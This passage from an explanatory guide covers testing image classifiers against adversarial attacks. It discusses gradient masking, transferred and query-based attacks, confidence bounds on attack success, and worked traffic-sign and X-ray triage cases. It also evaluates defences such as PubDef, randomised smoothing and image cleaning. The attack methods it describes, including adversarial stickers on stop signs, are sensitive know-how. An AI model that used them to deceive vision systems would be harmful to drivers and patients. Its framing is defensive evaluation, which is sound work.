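These rates include mistakes the networks make without any attack, but those mistakes can't explain the reversal because each row compares two attacks on the same network. With 10,000 images, a gap of nearly ten percentage points isn't due to chance either.

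The adversarially trained networks had learned to resist the attack, but also to produce gradients that pointed it in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers a network's loss for the first tiny step but raises it sharply after that. A one-step attack measures only the slope at the start, so it darkens the pixel when it should brighten it. A surrogate without this small dip gives the right direction, and an attack built on it can fool the target. Researchers call this effect *gradient masking* or *obfuscated gradients*. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that masking barely moves the boundaries between classes, so the model remains vulnerable to transferred attacks.

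Tramèr and colleagues confirmed that the adversarially trained model's gradients were misleading. The perturbations from one-step and many-step attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 in the ordinary Inception-v3, but only 0.02 in the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained model's gradients were also larger than the ordinary model's. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger.

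Gradients can also become useless by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks that became so confident during training that numerical rounding reduced their gradients to zero. The networks had no defence, but could look robust to an attack that relied on those gradients. A modified loss solved the problem.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that a popular form of adversarial training hides gradients in some runs but not others, even with the same settings. In the affected runs, the Square attack, which only queries the model, succeeded more often than PGD, which had full access to it. Testers therefore can't assume that a good white-box result for one version of a product holds for a retrained version, even if the supplier says the method hasn't changed.

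Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the transferred attacks succeed. If there are even a few such images, the tester should find out why the white-box attack failed on them, and could try random starting points, more steps, a different loss and attacks without gradients. Whatever the cause, the tester should count those images as white-box failures, since an attacker with full access could have used the same surrogates.

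A white-box attack outperforming a transferred one doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, since the surrogate may have been a poor choice. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence based on image compression that held up well against attacks using gradients computed through it but failed against black-box attacks. A tester with only one weak surrogate might have missed that failure.

### How much a result can prove

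If no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 1%. To find this limit, the tester looks for the rate p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If no transferred attack succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials. In 300 trials, a single success raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

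The limit applies only to the attacks in the test and to images like those in the sample. Testing more images gives a more precise estimate of a weak attack's success rate, but does not measure how often a stronger attack would succeed.

Trials also have to be independent. Attacking 100 images with three surrogates gives 300 results, but they aren't independent, because when one attack fails on an image, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The tester should treat each image as one trial and record whether any attack fooled the model.

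This also avoids a misleading average. Suppose attacks built on three surrogates succeed on 12%, 9% and 7% of the same images. The average is 9.3%. But if the 9% and the 7% all fall within the 12%, then 12% of images are vulnerable to at least one attack, and if there is no overlap, 28% are. If the successes were statistically independent, the figure would be

1 − 0.88 × 0.91 × 0.93 ≈ 25.5%

Only the results for individual images can show which figure is right. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting this per-image worst case.

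The worst case assumes that the attacker can try all three versions or knows which one will work. An attacker with one attempt who always uses the best surrogate would succeed 12% of the time. A report should give both figures and the full list of attacks, because adding attacks can raise the worst-case figure but never lower it.

Video needs particular care because neighbouring frames are so alike. Take 1,000 frames from 50 clips of 20 frames each, and suppose that the results within a clip have a correlation of 0.5. The equivalent number of independent frames is

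1,000 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 95

With no successes, the upper limit is then about 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent frames. Taking more frames from each clip barely helps, since even 1,000 frames from each of the 50 clips would be equivalent to only about 100 independent frames. Five frames from each of 200 clips would be equivalent to about 333.

If no attack succeeds, the tester can't estimate the correlation because all the results are the same. The cautious choice is to count each clip as one trial. This also suits a traffic-sign camera, because the car only needs to detect the sign at some point during the approach. If no attack succeeds in 50 approaches, the upper limit on the success rate is about 6%. The same problem arises with slices from one scan or photographs of one patient's two eyes, so a medical test should count patients.

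### Where interaction scores can help

Interaction scores can help explain a failure once an attack has found one. For example, if the damage appears only when nearly the whole image is visible, engineers might check how the model combines evidence from different regions. They would still need to rule out the simpler explanation that hiding most of the image also hides most of the perturbation.

Testers can also use the scores to compare versions of the same model. If the supplier retrains a network, a marked change in its interactions on the same images, with the same masking and sampling, is a reason to repeat the attacks, but an unchanged score is not a reason to skip them.

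The third use is designing attacks. Penalising interactions made PGD transfer better between convolutional networks, so an attack with this penalty could be one of several in the test. The tester would then use the attack's success rate on the product as evidence, rather than the score itself.

An acceptance test shouldn't use an interaction score as its pass mark. Nobody has shown that scores measured on clean images predict how well an unfamiliar image classifier resists attack, and scores for perturbations don't account for the target model. Djilani and colleagues say researchers used incomplete protocols to test ten explanations of transfer, including the interaction theory.

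A pass mark would also give suppliers a reason to improve the score instead of the product. They could improve it by adding a term to the training loss, as Deng and colleagues did, but nobody has shown that this makes an image classifier more robust. A bad score is only a reason to look for a failure, which a successful attack would demonstrate.

### When the supplier withholds the weights

A supplier may reasonably argue for secrecy. Fenaux and colleagues analysed the choice of surrogate as a game between attacker and defender, and found that merely revealing whether a model is defended can sometimes make it less secure. This is a reason to avoid publishing the information, but the supplier can still give it to a tester in confidence.

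Ideally, an independent laboratory would receive the weights under a confidentiality agreement and run the white-box test. Alternatively, the tester could run their own attack software on the supplier's computers and take away only the results. The supplier would keep the weights, and the tester could still compare the two kinds of attack image by image.

If the supplier refuses both, it could provide a sealed copy of the model that answers unlimited queries. The tester could then run transferred and query-based attacks, and train a surrogate on the answers. Scores for every class would allow stronger attacks than a single label, so they would be more useful even if customers see only the label. A query-based attack that beat the supplier's own white-box result would be a strong sign of hidden gradients.

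The weakest option is for the supplier to run the tester's images and send back the answers. The tester should mix the attacked images with clean and noisy copies, in random order and under neutral file names, so that the supplier can't easily treat the attacked ones differently. The tester should then rerun a sample of the images on the delivered product to check that it gives the same answers.

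A buyer who gets no cooperation can still test a purchased unit as an outsider would. The result would apply only to attackers without the weights, so the buyer should record white-box robustness as unknown.

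## What should decide whether a system is accepted?

An acceptance decision should depend on what a successful attack would make the whole system do and who could carry it out. The attack success rate is only one input to that decision. Some researchers doubt that such attacks matter much in practice, because a saboteur usually has easier options.

### The sceptics' case

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. They also doubt the value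 of a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, report that real attackers use simple tactics, so security staff haven't made adversarial defences a priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that defences for software that detects network intrusions take a lot of resources and achieve little, though that field differs considerably from vision. Confirmed adversarial attacks are also rare or absent in vehicles and hospitals.

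Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, note that altering a scan undetected takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record. They also calculate when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. Leaving out the cost of training, their model favours the robust version if

p · cₐ · (A − z) > (1 − p) · cₙ · z

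Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. The harm from an error is cₐ under attack and cₙ otherwise. The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and an error under attack is as harmful as any other error. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does more harm overall than the ordinary model. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful, the robust model can lose 8.7 points. The choice between the models therefore depends heavily on how much more harmful errors under attack are than other errors.

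### Why transferred attacks still matter

Raff and colleagues argue against paying for a robust model, but their argument doesn't extend to testing. A test usually costs much less than retraining, and a buyer needs its results to judge whether retraining is worthwhile. The share of attacks could also rise quickly if someone found a way to profit from an attack or published a pattern that worked.

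An adversarial sticker can do more damage than a bag over a road sign. Someone will probably remove the bag quickly, but people can still read a sign with a sticker on it, so the sticker may stay up for much longer and affect every passing car with the same software. Anyone with the design can print more copies. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) single out attacks built on public models because they need few resources and little skill, and because keeping the target's weights secret doesn't stop them.

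Products that share a component may also share its weaknesses, as with the noise pattern that fooled seven pathology models. Hanrui Wang and colleagues argue that this applies to defences too, because an attacker can use a public defence as a surrogate for a similar one that a supplier keeps secret.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that companies distribute to users, because a determined attacker can extract the model and attack it with full access. The sign reader in a car is one such model.

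A tester can settle part of the dispute by including simple sabotage in the test, such as covering a sign completely or editing a patient's record, and comparing the harm with that of the adversarial attack. If the simple method does as much harm for as long, a more robust classifier would achieve little, and the supplier should fix the simpler problem first.

### From a wrong answer to a hazard

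Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes two ways to make such a system fail. An attacker can aim for the specific wrong answer that leads to a specific failure, or cause any wrong answer and see what the car does. The first approach works better but requires knowledge that outsiders often lack. A tester with the supplier's help can start from a hazard, such as running a stop sign, and work back to the model errors that would cause it.

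In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how much detection errors affect driving. They filmed stop signs altered by adversarial attacks, using five combinations of attack and detector, and recorded how often the detector found the sign at each distance. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator. The most successful attack had a 71.2% success rate, but none of the five made the simulated car run the stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds.

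The 71.2% figure is misleading because it averages over distances of up to 45 metres, and the detector couldn't find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. An unaltered sign would score 66.4% if averaged the same way. Between 5 and 10 metres, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the attacks were weak than that the cars were safe. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the sign's size in the camera image, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, whereas a real sticker probably hides the sign for many frames in a row, which would make tracking harder. A tester should attack the whole system and count hazards, because no fixed factor converts a detector's error rate into a crash rate.

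The next step is to grade the hazards by severity. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a car freezing as a low-severity failure and a car leaving the road or its route as a high-severity one. The grades have to suit the setting, since a car that freezes in a fast lane could cause a serious crash.

A buyer can then set stricter limits for more severe hazards and for attacks that require less access. For example, they might reject a car that an outsider can repeatedly cause to crash, but accept one in which an insider can turn off the sign display.

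### Worked case: a traffic-sign reader

All the numbers in this example are invented. A supplier offers the same sign reader in two cars. The first car only displays the sign to the driver, while the second stops by itself. The tester uses several surrogate models to design 50 stickers, then drives each car past every sticker several times. Three of the stickers hide the stop sign from the sign reader on every run, and the other 47 never do.

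When the sign is missing from the display, 5% of drivers in the first car fail to stop, compared with 4% of drivers who have no sign display at all. The second car fails to stop 60% of the time, because its driver often doesn't take over soon enough.

Suppose 400 cars of each type pass the junction every day, and a sticker stays up for three days. The table gives the expected number of missed stops in those 1,200 approaches, after subtracting the 4% that would happen without a display in the first car.

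| | Average over all 50 stickers | One of the three working stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Car that displays the sign | 0.7 | 12 |
| Car that stops by itself | 43 | 720 |

The decision should use the second column, because no single sticker produces the average result and an attacker who owns the car can drive past several stickers and choose one that works. Repeatable failures like these are realistic, because both successful attacks in the rooftop test of production cars worked on every run.

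The tester also covers the sign with a bag. The second car fails just as often, but someone removes the bag after two hours, by which time the car has missed about 20 stops. The sticker causes 36 times as many missed stops only because it stays up 36 times as long.

The buyer accepts the first car, with a clear warning that the display can miss signs. They send the second back and ask for a map of stop sign locations, which would also help with bags and fallen signs. Before accepting the new version, they test false signs separately, because sudden braking is a different hazard with its own severity.

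### Worked case: a triage tool

In another example with invented numbers, a hospital wants a tool that flags X-rays showing a collapsed lung. As in the earlier triage example, doctors read flagged X-rays within 15 minutes and others within six hours. The longer wait raises a patient's risk of serious harm by nine percentage points. Transferred attacks remove the flag from 30% of the X-rays the tool normally flags.

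An intruder who alters 50 of these X-rays would remove 15 flags and cause about 1.4 cases of serious harm on average. The supplier offers an adversarially trained version that halves the attack's success rate but misses five more urgent X-rays in 100. If the hospital takes 2,000 urgent X-rays a year, then even without any attacks, this version would delay 100 more patients and cause nine more cases of serious harm annually. It would prevent about 0.7 cases per intrusion, so it would reduce harm overall only if there were more than 13 such intrusions a year.

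The hospital therefore keeps the more accurate version and accepts it on two conditions. Doctors must read every chest X-ray within an hour, which limits the harm from a missing flag, whatever the cause. The system must also check that nobody has altered the image or the flag. If it checked only the image, the intruder could delete the flag instead, the kind of shortcut Raff and colleagues have in mind.

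### Adversarial training and defences against public models

If a product fails because its classifier is too easy to fool, the supplier can retrain the classifier. Adversarial training is the most dependable method, but it can reduce accuracy substantially. Sitawarin and colleagues developed PubDef, an alternative that loses less accuracy and defends against attackers who use only public models. It trains a network on PGD examples transferred from three or four public models trained with different methods.

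The researchers tested it with 264 attacks, combining each of 11 methods with each of 24 public surrogates. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly with no attack and under the most successful attack. DVERGE and TRS are ensembles of models trained to have different weaknesses.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
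| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef also resists attacks it wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst of all the attacks was only 1.7 percentage points lower than under the worst attack used in training. On ImageNet, it was 7.6 points lower.

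The ImageNet comparison may be unfair to adversarial training because the attackers' surrogates may have included the baseline or a near copy, which would make the transfer attack almost a white-box one. The baseline, a public ResNet-50, and the defended surrogates all came from RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues list a white-box accuracy of 34.96% for what appears to be the baseline network, close to the 36.2% in the table.

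Even so, the table helps show when each defence is worth using. In the formula from Raff and colleagues, a buyer can replace A − z with the measured accuracy under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, PubDef is worth using on ImageNet when more than 2.8% of images are attacks. The threshold for adversarial training is 32%, and it would still be 22% if attacks didn't reduce its accuracy at all. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as other errors, the thresholds fall to about one image in 3,500 for PubDef and one in 210 for adversarial training.

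PubDef fails against attacks outside its threat model. PGD with full access to the model reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the query-based Square attack reduced it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers could extract the weights from a product installed on users' devices, or train a private surrogate. PubDef is therefore better suited to a hospital's remote server than to a car, and a tester should include surrogates that aren't public.

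Attacks with full access to the model have reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers without defeating the defense. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the best such model still classified 59.56% of images correctly under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Adversarial examples can transfer between defended models, but only to a limited extent. When Hanrui Wang and colleagues built examples on each of four adversarially trained classifiers and tested them on the others, plain PGD succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images at the same budget.

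### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. It can also provide a guarantee, called *certified robustness*. If the leading class wins on at least a share q of the noisy copies, no perturbation with an overall (Euclidean) size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

can change the answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The system estimates q by sampling, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

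For example, with σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and q = 0.99, R is about 1.16. An ImageNet input contains 150,528 colour values, so if the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.76/255 per value, less than one brightness step. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee but makes the image harder to classify.

A valid guarantee holds against any attack within its perturbation limit, but an attacker can exceed that limit. In the 2026 benchmark, which allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, I-FGSM succeeded on 26.2% of images against a smoothed model and GRA on 43.1%. These figures include images the model would misclassify without an attack, which probably account for most of the 26.2%. A buyer should ask what share of images the supplier can certify at the perturbation limit in the threat model.

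### Image cleaning and diverse ensembles

Some suppliers add a step that cleans the image before classification. DiffPure, for example, adds noise and then removes it with an image generator. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM fooled a system with DiffPure on 8.7% of images, but GRA fooled it on 41.3%.

An attack designed to defeat image cleaning does much better. Hanrui Wang and colleagues built one by running PGD through a short version of the cleaning process, with only three denoising steps. When the attack had access to the classifier, it usually defeated other cleaners too. Wang and colleagues warn that switching randomly between cleaners may not help, because the same image can defeat several of them.

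Ensembles can also share weaknesses. In the CIFAR-10 results above, DVERGE and TRS were slightly more accurate than a single adversarially trained network on clean images but less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, TRS was more accurate than the single network under attack (39.1% against 32.8%) but less accurate on clean images. Djilani and colleagues found that combining a defended network with an ordinary one can make transfer easier. A supplier who relies on diversity should therefore show that attacks on one member fail on the others.

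### Checks across time and sensors

Changing how a car combines several detections can take less work than retraining its classifier, but a change that protects against one attack may make another easier. The table uses the earlier example of an approach with five independent periods and an attack that has a 50% chance of succeeding in each.

| Rule for accepting a sign | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of creating a false sign |
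|---|---|---|
| Detected in at least one period | 3% | 97% |
| Detected in at least three periods | 50% | 50% |
| Detected in all five periods | 97% | 3% |

The best rule depends on which error is more dangerous. A supplier could use different rules for different responses, such as displaying a sign after one detection but braking hard only after several. The improved attacks by Wang, Luo and colleagues show that tracking isn't a reliable defence against an attacker who plans for it.

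A second sensor helps only if it measures something the attack doesn't change. A map can confirm a permanent sign but not a temporary one at roadworks. The tester should therefore design an attack on the combined system and include cases where one source is wrong or missing.

This need for new attacks applies to every remedy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes attacks that got around seven of the nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. If a supplier returns with a repaired product, the tester should rerun the original attack images as a first check, then build an attack that takes the repair into account.

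### When to test again

A change to the model's weights, the pretrained network underneath, or the steps that prepare the image should trigger a new test. New weights need testing even if the supplier used the same training method, because the robustness of some methods varies from run to run. The contract should require the supplier to report these changes, since a buyer may not notice them. If researchers find an attack on a public foundation model, every product built on it needs checking.

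Raff and colleagues recommend regular retraining, such as every quarter, because an attack designed for the old version may stop working. But retraining makes the old test result less reliable. A practical compromise is to run the stored attack images on every update and repeat the full test after major changes. The stored images can reveal that an update has made the product worse, but they can't show that the product is safe from new attacks.

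A product can become easier to attack without changing, because newly published defended models can give attackers better surrogates. Djilani and colleagues examined the 20 leading ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of the developers had considered whether their work might help such attacks. There is therefore reason to retest a product when someone publishes a model that resembles it.

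Attack methods improve too. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS (2025) transferred far better than MI-FGSM (2018). An acceptance result should therefore expire. A year is a reasonable starting point, with a shorter period for severe hazards that an outsider could cause. If the result expires before a new test, the buyer could turn off automatic braking but keep the sign display, or stop using triage flags to delay other scans.

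### Reporting incidents

The operator should save the original image or video, the software version, and the system's output whenever the system makes a serious perception error. Staff should photograph a suspicious sign before cleaning or replacing it. Without this evidence, investigators may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Suppliers should collect reports from all their customers, because a pattern across ten hospitals may look like a single strange result at each one.

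Raff and colleagues also suggest checking a random sample of predictions against careful human labels. If an audit of 3,000 images finds no successful attack, the share of images successfully attacked is probably below 0.1%. That is well under the 2.8% at which PubDef becomes worthwhile if errors under attack are as harmful as other errors. But if they are 100 times as harmful, a share of one in 3,500 would justify PubDef, and the audit can't rule that out. A random audit could also easily miss a sticker at one junction, so the operator still needs to investigate individual incidents.
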